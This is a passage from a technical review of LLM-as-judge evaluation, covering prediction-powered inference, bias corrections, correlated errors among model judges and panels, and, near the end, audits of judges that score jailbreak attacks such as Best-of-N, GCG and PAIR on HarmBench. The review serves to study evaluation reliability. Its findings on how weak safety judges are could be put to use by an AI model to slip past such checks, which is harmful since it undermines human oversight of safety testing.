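The measured savings were usually smaller than the limit allows. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used leading models of 2024 as judges and computed the best possible savings factor from the correlation between true and judged scores. The factor stayed below two except when these models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B, a case where the theorem does not require this. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts who compared pairs of chatbot replies, the factor came close to two for some of the six models and never exceeded it.

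A judge can also give a probability instead of a verdict. When Llama-3.1-405B scored each MMLU answer by the probability it gave to that answer, the savings factor grew. It stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for the slightly weaker GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, but rose slightly above two for Llama-3-70B, which was five percentage points less accurate than the judge.

Splitting the test by subject could help if a judge that is worse overall is better in some subjects. The factor was below two in all 57 subjects when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude, and exceeded two in only six when Claude judged GPT-4. Earlier applications of PPI to language models had similar results. According to Dorner and colleagues, the gain was rarely equivalent to more than 50% extra labels and never reached 100%.

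These models are all old now, but the limit depends only on how strong the judge is relative to the model it grades. A stronger judge greatly reduces the number of true labels needed to test older or smaller models, and the limit returns once the tested model is as strong as the judge.

### Reusing a judge's error rates

PPI needs new human labels for every tested model. To avoid this, a tester can measure the judge's p and q once and use them to correct every model's score. Lee and colleagues recommend a correction of this kind, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

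corrected score = (judge's pass rate + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

For the judge that passes 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, a pass rate of 84% gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 90%, the true score in the earlier example.

The denominator, p + q − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correction divides by J, so a poor judge magnifies every error in the estimated rates. With a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the numerator becomes an error of ten percentage points in the result.

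*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can go wrong when two models share one set of error rates. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using two other models as judges. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

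| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead. Correcting both models with shared error rates made that lead 2.6 times as large with Mistral Large as judge and almost twice as large with Gemma 4, and the true difference fell well outside both intervals. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. Only PPI put the right model ahead, and it overstated the lead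 by about ten points, possibly because the questions with human labels differed by chance from the rest.

PPI did better because its best weight λ shrinks towards zero as J does, so it relies on the human labels when the judge is useless. Fiedler shows that this no longer holds if PPI's labels also come from another model. PPI is then unbiased only if λ = 1/J, which makes it the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

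Measuring J separately for each model can show that a shared correction is unreliable, but it does not catch every case. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded the true lead of 0.3 points. PPI's estimates were within about a point of the truth.

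### When error rates depend on the kind of answer

A judge's error rates can differ between models even if it doesn't know which model it is grading, because some models produce more answers that are hard to judge. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, study this for agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long runs can differ from short ones in other ways.

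If a tester corrects an agent's score with average rates p₀ and q₀, but the judge's rates on this agent's runs are p and q, the error that remains is:

[b(p − p₀) + (1 − b)(q₀ − q)] / (p₀ + q₀ − 1)

Suppose a judge recognises, on average, 85% of successes and 85% of failures, but only 50% of the successes of an agent that needs long runs. If that agent succeeds 60% of the time, correcting its score with the average rates leaves an error of 0.6 × (−0.35) / 0.7 = −0.30, so its "corrected" success rate is 30%. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time in short, easily judged runs would rank above it.

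Ameur and colleagues tested this on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. The standard correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials, even though it used the exact average error rates. When people checked randomly chosen runs of each agent, the largest bias fell below 0.3 points. Running the same judge several times and taking a majority vote does not reliably fix the problem, because voting reinforces the judge's most common verdict on each kind of run, whether or not it is correct.

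Measuring the error rates separately for each kind of run works in principle, but it needs many labels. With 48 kinds, defined by length, type of task and use of tools, 600 labels gave usable error rates for kinds that made up only 21% of the agents' runs. With 4,800 labels, that share rose to 81%, and the average error of the estimates fell from 18.8 to 7.7 points. Randomly checking 12% of the runs kept the average error at about 2 points throughout.

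The random checks used a method related to PPI that can give some runs a higher chance of being checked than others. A statistical model predicts each run's success from its features and the judge's verdict. When people check a run, the method divides the prediction's error by the run's chance of selection, so that each checked run also represents similar unchecked ones. Testers can then check the runs with the least certain outcomes more often. This helped little in a simulation, where uniform sampling had only about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation.

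The tester's choice of when to stop matters because ordinary confidence intervals assume a fixed sample size. In 200 simulated audits, Ameur and colleagues recalculated 95% intervals after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A tester who stops as soon as the interval looks decisive will be wrong much more often than the nominal 5%. Confidence sequences, which are wider intervals designed for continuous checking, contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of the audits.

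### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

The factor-two limit arises because PPI has to learn about the judge from the same few human labels. If a tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, human labels would matter much less. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the variance for this ideal case. With N answers scored only by the judge and n also labelled by people, each human label becomes worth:

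1 + (N / n) r²

With 50 judged answers per human label and an r² of 0.5, the factor is 26, and it keeps growing as the judge scores more answers.

A small mistake in the rates assumed for a judge causes an error in the estimated failure rate that no amount of data removes. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests, and a judge flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the good answers. The judge then flags 13.5% of all answers. A tester who believes it flags only 8% of the good answers would calculate a failure rate of (13.5 − 8) / (80 − 8), or 7.6%, which is more than 50% too high. Believing it catches 82% of failures instead of 80% would give 4.9%, which is almost correct. False alarms matter more when failures are rare, because there are many more good answers to flag by mistake.

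Shen and colleagues search for the failure rate and the judge's two error rates that make the human and judge labels most probable, considering only error rates within a plausible range. They calculate this range from the human labels, so it narrows as labels accumulate. The method assumes that verdicts are pass or fail and that the judge has the same error rates on labelled and unlabelled answers. Unlike PPI, it accepts a small bias to reduce random variation, so the factor-two limit for unbiased methods does not strictly apply to it.

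In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, fell by up to about 9% compared with the standard methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately reduced it by up to about 23% on the comments and more than 30% on the chatbot answers, mostly when human labels were scarce. Since the mean squared error of an ordinary estimate is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having roughly 40% more labels. According to the theory, the advantage is largest in small samples because the bias from slightly wrong assumed error rates stays the same as data accumulate, while the variance of the unconstrained method keeps falling. The proofs cover only fixed assumed rates, not the ranges used in practice, which come from the same labels as the estimate.

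A tester who trusts only minimum values for p and q can still calculate a range for the true rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive it for models that sort texts into two categories, such as toxic and harmless. Suppose the model flags a share w of the texts, at least a share p of the toxic ones, and wrongly flags at most 1 − q of the harmless ones. Then:

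(w + q − 1) / q ≤ true toxic share ≤ w / p

In one example, experts had established that 65% of 1,000 chatbot responses were toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. It correctly flagged 79.5% of the toxic ones (p) and correctly left 87.1% of the non-toxic ones unflagged (q). If these rates are exact, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers 65%. If they are only minimums, the true share could be anywhere from 49.7% to 70.7%. Accounting for the limited sample used to estimate p and q widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, which were less accurate, did not narrow it.

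Without any assumption about p and q, a tester can learn nothing about the true share from the verdicts. Any verdicts could come from a judge that flags toxic and harmless texts equally often, and then any share from 0% to 100% is possible. Assuming that the judge flags toxic texts at least as often as harmless ones does not help, because the two rates could still be equal. Chen and colleagues show that adding more models does not help either without assumptions about how their errors are related. A panel of models can replace true labels only under stronger assumptions, such as independent errors.

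### Biases that comparisons cannot reveal

Many judges compare two answers and choose the better one, and they often prefer wordy answers. In a trial by Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. A common remedy is to fit a statistical model in which the judge's preference depends on quality and wordiness:

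preference for A over B = (quality of A + c × wordiness of A) − (quality of B + c × wordiness of B)

Comparisons alone cannot determine c, the number meant to measure the bias so that the tester can subtract it. If every wordy answer were one unit better than the tester thought, and c were one unit smaller, all the predicted preferences would stay the same. No set of comparisons can therefore distinguish a judge that favours wordiness from one that favours quality when the wordy answers happen to be better. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Changing c did not affect how well the model fitted the data, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help.

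Software still produces a value for c, because the usual method includes a prior, an assumption about which values are likely. In effect, the prior assumes that wordiness and quality are unrelated. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which this was true and asked fifteen judges to find the best five. For five cheaper judges, the correction raised the share of the best answers found by 20 to 32 percentage points. For most of the strongest judges it changed nothing, because they found all five without it. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries in which people rated longer ones higher, the same correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

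A few trusted labels can show whether the correction is safe to use. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if the corrected ranking agreed with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking did. In 6,000 trials at each sample size, this rule never applied the correction where it would have done harm, provided there were at least ten comparisons. But where the correction could have helped, the rule applied it in only 34% of trials with ten comparisons and 59% with 40.

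Testers can also avoid the problem by writing each answer in a short and a long version with the same content. Quality then cancels out when the judge compares the two, so the judge's preference measures c directly. With this design, more comparisons did improve the estimate of the bias. The method works only where testers can rewrite the answers without changing their quality.

Telling a judge to ignore presentation can make it less able to detect real differences between answers. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested this with answers that displayed citations. On one set of paired answers with the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time. Strong instructions to ignore citations removed the preference, and three commercial judges still picked the correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time. But they began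 to call ties between correct answers when one had more complete reasoning, even though two people had independently preferred the more complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs.

Zhao and colleagues largely avoided the loss by splitting the task in two. The judge first rewrote both answers in a neutral form that kept their reasoning, then compared the rewrites. It chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases, but this took two model calls per comparison instead of one. Without the human verdicts, the extra ties would have looked as if the bias had been successfully removed.

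## Whether several oracles correct one another's errors

Researchers often deal with an unreliable oracle by using several and taking a vote. Zhang and colleagues did this with the three models that filter their FMR images, and they give a statistical argument for preferring a group of models to a single fixed dataset. The argument works only if the models make independent errors. Researchers have since found that language models make many of the same mistakes.

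### The variance argument

Zhang and colleagues treat each dataset as an imperfect sample of the world. They assume that a dataset's average equals the true average plus a random error, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. A conventional model learns from one dataset, so its estimate of the true average has a variance of 1. A group of foundation models learns from m datasets of sizes n₁ to nₘ, and pooling them gives:

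variance = (n₁² + … + nₘ²) / (n₁ + … + nₘ)²

This is at most 1 and equals 1/m if the datasets are the same size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a test biased towards a group of foundation models is better than one biased towards a conventional dataset.

The formula omits the products of different datasets' errors. Zhang and colleagues drop these terms because each error averages zero, but the product of two such errors averages zero only if they are also uncorrelated. Two datasets collected from the same websites may well overestimate the same things, in which case the product is positive on average.

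Suppose instead that m sources each have an error variance of v, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of c. The variance of their sum contains m terms of size v and m(m − 1) terms of size cv. Dividing by m² gives:

variance of the mean = [mv + m(m − 1)cv] / m² = v(c + (1 − c)/m)

Adding sources shrinks only the second part, so the variance never falls below vc. With a correlation of 0.4, that limit is 0.4v, and three sources reduce the variance to 0.6v and nine to 0.47v.

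Averaging also does not remove an error that all the sources make in the same direction. If every dataset contains too few unusual pictures of primates, the pooled dataset does too. And the argument is about estimating the average of some data, which does not guarantee fewer mistakes when an oracle has to decide whether a particular picture shows a cat.

### A vote of three oracles

Suppose three oracles are each right on 90% of items, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong when two or three of them are wrong:

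3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three are wrong on exactly the same items, the vote is wrong 10% of the time and the extra oracles add nothing. Now suppose that half of each oracle's errors are common to all three. They fail together on 5% of items, and on the other 95% each fails independently with a probability of 5.26%, which brings its total to 10%. The vote is then wrong on:

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) = 5.8%

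More oracles of the same kind could lower this to 5%, but no further.

A stricter filter accepts an image only if all three oracles accept it. Suppose each oracle wrongly rejects 10% of valid images, which kept their label, and wrongly accepts 10% of invalid ones, which lost it. If the oracles' errors are independent, the filter accepts only 0.1% of the invalid images but rejects 27% of the valid ones. If all three oracles share half of their errors, it accepts 5% of the invalid images and rejects 19% of the valid ones. Requiring unanimity therefore doesn't remove the shared errors, and it discards many valid images, probably the harder ones.

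The accuracy of a majority vote depends on more than how strongly each pair of oracles' errors is correlated. Suppose three oracles are each wrong on 10 of 100 items, and each pair shares two wrong items. If every pair shares the same two, the majority is wrong on two items. If each pair shares a different two, the majority is wrong on six, although every pairwise correlation is unchanged.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations also cannot determine how often all the models in a group fail together. That rate matters because no vote can pick a correct answer that no model gave. Chen tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed rate is a rough estimate because it rests on so few cases, and some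 of the 17 may be faults in the answer key or the automatic grading.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

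Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models that are as accurate as these two and whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models each give the correct option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65%. If their observed agreement is 80%, CAPA is 0.42. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more often than unrelated models would.

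Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that models built from one another would not distort the result. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Wrong answer keys may explain some of it, because when the official answer is wrong, good models tend to agree on the right one, and CAPA counts this as a shared mistake.

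*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models may choose the same one without having anything else in common. Whatever their cause, shared errors make a vote among models less reliable to the same degree.

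Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agree most on wrong answers. On Helm, pairs agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points more often when they had the same developer. On HuggingFace, having the same base architecture added 7.6 points, the same developer 6.6, and higher accuracy about 5. Choosing models from different companies therefore helps somewhat, but the strongest models still tend to make the same mistakes.

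Model names are also not always enough to identify a connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated. This is weaker evidence of shared errors, because an eccentric human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

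### Judges give similar models higher scores

Shared mistakes also affect judges that grade other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. They measured accuracy and CAPA separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

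Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, and they were generally lower for larger judges. The control is imperfect because a model may do better or worse in free text than its multiple-choice accuracy suggests. One likely cause of the remaining correlation is that judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

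Some leaderboards try to avoid this bias by leaving the judge out of the ranking. That removes the judge's scores for its own answers but not its generous scores for similar models. A panel of judges has the same problem if its members resemble one another and some of the models they grade.

Kim and colleagues used the best model from each developer as an answer key. Each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

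### When two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how much of this overlap comes from low accuracy and how much from correlated errors. They had 15 open models from five families judge claims from five datasets as true or false. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

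false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.3, both accept the same 8.8% of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.2 lowers this overlap to 7.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.3 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.1%, so a more accurate pair can be safer than a more diverse one.

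Gorbett and colleagues compared the models' answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to separate true claims from false ones using a model's internal activations. Probes could expose a mistake that two models share, because the models' activations might differ even when their answers match. The models' answers were biased towards "yes", so the researchers adjusted the cut-off until answers and probes accepted the same share of claims. False agreement was then 13.3% for answers and 9.1% for one type of probe.

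Almost all of the improvement came from accuracy. The independent term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, and the correlation term only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 against 0.25). The probes also had the advantage of being trained on labelled claims, unlike the answers.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two of the five families had only one model each. These models were less accurate and counted only in cross-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse. Without those two families, the correlation was still lower across families, but false agreement fell by at most about one percentage point. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs,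 from 0.5% to 29%, so a tester would learn more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

Testers can find some shared errors without labels by asking models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, both models must be wrong about one of them. As with other metamorphic tests, consistent wrong answers pass, so the check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the adjustment for the bias towards "yes", the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreement between models, depending on the dataset.

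### Where the three measures differ

| Study | What it counts | What it controls for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement beyond chance, on right and wrong answers | Accuracy; links between models from one developer | The share of items on which both are wrong |
| Kim and colleagues | Identical answers when both are wrong | Developer, architecture, size and accuracy, by regression | The share of items on which both are wrong |
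| Gorbett and colleagues | False claims that both accept | How often each model answers "true"; differences in accuracy | Questions with more than two possible answers |

The figures from these studies are not interchangeable. Two models that are both wrong on the same 1% of questions, always with the same answer, score 100% on Kim and colleagues' measure, yet they would rarely cause a vote to give the wrong answer. The measure is also uninformative for pass-or-fail verdicts, because two wrong verdicts on the same answer are always identical. For judges and filters, the rate of joint failure and the correlation between errors are more useful.

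None of the studies establishes why models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues note that showing cause and effect would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable. All three studies test language models, so they do not measure how often CLIP, CoCa and ConvNeXt accept the same bad image. Finding out would require human-labeled altered images and a count of the errors the models share.

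### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a whole panel against human labels. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The variance formula above then gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

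effective votes = m / (1 + (m − 1)c) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Keeping only one judge per family did not help either, as the seven remaining judges were worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

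Some of the correlation comes from ambiguous sentences. By the same measure, ten randomly drawn human labels were worth only four to six independent votes, because people disagree with the majority on many of the same items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

All nine judges on the panel gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. About 0.02% would be expected to be wrong if the judges had erred independently, so their agreement was a less reliable sign of correctness than it seemed. Judges that score chatbots for safety can also agree on a wrong verdict.

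Larger panels do little better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes on the same kinds of task. The paper also compared how the panel's answers were split with how people's were, which preserves information about ambiguous items. By that standard, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels. The paper's projections suggest that more judges of the same kind would add very little.

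Voting can also let weaker models outvote a strong one. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined votes among groups of three language models on three benchmarks, where the vote beat the group's best member in 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of groups, respectively. In every group, another member was right on some questions that the best one got wrong. Often, one of the models had the correct answer but the majority did not choose it.

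### Where panels help

A tester without labelled data usually doesn't know which oracle is best. A panel protects against choosing a poor one, even if it rarely beats its best member. Kohli's nine judges were right on 67.5% of items on average, while the panel was right on 72.0%, 4.5 points more than a judge picked at random would average.

The best judge can also change with the task. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best at judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the worst at judging whether the summary was complete. Selecting a different set of judges for each item beat both a fixed panel and the best single judge.

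Cost was part of the original case for panels. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of several smaller models from different families outperformed one large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased towards answers from its own members' families. Those models are long outdated, but many testers still have to choose between a panel and a single large judge.

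Panels help most when a problem has many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write twelve solutions to each problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The most common answer among the twelve was right for 36.7% of the problems. Accuracy rose to 56.7%, the highest possible with those solutions, when four models from different developers each solved the problem once and their most common answer decided which of the twelve to pick. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain was six problems, but Liu also found a clear gain on a set of 674 olympiad problems, from 65.4% to 72.6%.

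An AIME problem has many possible answers, so models that make different mistakes rarely reach the same wrong one. The four models never all agreed on a wrong answer on AIME 2024. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, all four agreed on a wrong answer for 14.3% of questions, and the panel's gain was only 2.4 points.

When models make different mistakes, the FMR vote is somewhat protected against accepting bad images but not against rejecting good ones. The panel accepts a picture that no longer shows a cat only if at least two models make the same mistake and answer "cat". But if a picture still shows a cat and one model answers "fox" while another answers "dog", both answers count towards rejection.

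Unanimous panels suit cases where accepting a bad item is worse than rejecting a good one. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had up to six models review database queries written by themselves or other models, and determined the correct verdicts by running each query on ten test databases. Small unanimous panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries than single judges while still passing many correct ones, though the results depended heavily on which models were on the panel. Rejected queries can go to a person for review, whereas a robustness test may discard the images it rejects.

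Careful selection can improve a panel without making it larger. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate of 32 judges and replaced at most two. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replaced judges were among the six most accurate but duplicated other strong members, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. Selecting judges this way requires labelled items, because a tester cannot otherwise know whether a weaker judge adds useful variety or just more mistakes.

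Disagreement between judges also helps locate errors. When any of Kohli's judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% when they were unanimous. Sending disputed items to people first would therefore find errors faster than checking at random, but it would miss the mistakes the judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models repeated another judge's wrong answer on 73 of the 84 items where that judge was confidently wrong, so comparing that judge with the jury would have exposed only 11 of those errors.

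### Agreement between programs is not proof

Programmers face the same problem when they use existing programs to check new tests. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had language models write tests for programming-contest tasks. A test pairs an input with the correct output. The models' outputs were unreliable. On tasks set aside for evaluation, one model's outputs matched those of three accepted programs only 28% of the time, and the other's 50%, even though the comparison covered only inputs on which the three programs agreed.

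A common shortcut is to run one program that the contest accepted and treat its output as correct. This fails when the input breaks the task's rules, for example with a negative number where the task allows only positive ones. The accepted program may then print anything, and any program that prints something else appears faulty.

Liang and colleagues first selected tests using a single accepted program, then ran the other accepted programs on them and removed every test on which any of these programs crashed or gave a different output. Before this check, creating new tests by altering the models' test inputs seemed to raise the share of faulty programs caught by 11.6 and 12.6 percentage points for the two models. Afterwards, the gains were 2.1 and 2.2 points, so more than four fifths of the apparent improvement had come from relying on one program. Comparing several programs probably worked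 well because a task's rules don't determine the output for an invalid input, so separately written programs often behave differently on it.

Liang and colleagues still describe the surviving tests as confirmed by the panel rather than correct, because accepted programs can share a hidden fault. They also had two doctoral students examine 300 of the 1,110 inputs the panel had rejected, without telling them how any program had behaved. When their judgments were weighted to represent all the rejected inputs, the students agreed that 94.4% were invalid and 3.6% were valid. Disagreement between programs therefore usually meant that the input was invalid, though the panel also discarded some valid ones. The students saw only rejected inputs, so estimating how often all the programs agreed on a wrong output would require people to check a sample of the accepted tests too.

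## Human audits of judges that score language models under attack

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and testers check that training by trying to break it with attacks, which are called jailbreaks when they succeed. The answers are free text, so a tester cannot match them against a key. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" does not work well, because a model may apologise and then comply, or agree and then write nothing useful. Someone has to read each answer, and one attack method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists scale and cost among the usual reasons for using a model as the judge. Researchers assume that such a judge can stand in for people, and they can check this by having people label a sample of the same answers.

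### Attack success rate, precision and recall

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge flags an answer as harmful. The judge's precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags.

Suppose a tester sends 100 requests and gets one answer to each. Twenty answers are harmful. The judge flags 30 answers, of which 18 are harmful:

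reported ASR = 30 / 100 = 30%

precision = 18 / 30 = 60%

recall = 18 / 20 = 90%

Multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision gives 18%, which removes the false alarms but omits the two harmful answers the judge missed. Dividing 18% by the judge's recall of 0.9 corrects for those misses and gives 20%. Estimating precision requires human labels only for the answers the judge flagged. Estimating recall also requires labels for answers the judge cleared, which auditors often skip because most are plain refusals.

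Even if a judge is equally accurate on two models, their ASRs may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge scores 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

The number of attempts matters too, because testers often count a request as a success if any one of many answers is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and another scored 31% with one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, the attack success rate was 83%. An earlier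 study, using a somewhat different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model.

### An audit of 6,642 flagged answers

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested judges under the conditions in which researchers use them. They used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to attack four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, and Qwen-3-32B.

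The paper's five attack methods differ in how much they use a judge's verdict. Best-of-N (BoN) collects many answers and uses a judge to select one. GCG-REINFORCE feeds the verdict back into its search. The paper classifies GCG, PAIR and direct prompting (sending the request unaltered) as methods that don't use the verdict, although its description of PAIR mentions feedback from a judge.

A judge called StrongREJECT first scored all the answers, and people labelled only those it flagged. They saw the original request and rated the answer from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. The ratings measure willingness to comply, so instructions that would not work in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside labellers to label the other 4,272. The outside labellers first had to pass a ten-question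 quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the outside labels in them.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts look right, since the paper also notes that answers become rarer as the harm rating rises. So StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 answers, and people considered almost four in five of them harmless.

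Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges, all specialised safety models from 2024: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier. They used 2,746 of the answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time overall.

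Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless did not help. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the probability that JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. This probability is a common measure of how well a judge separates the two, and it does not depend on the cut-off.

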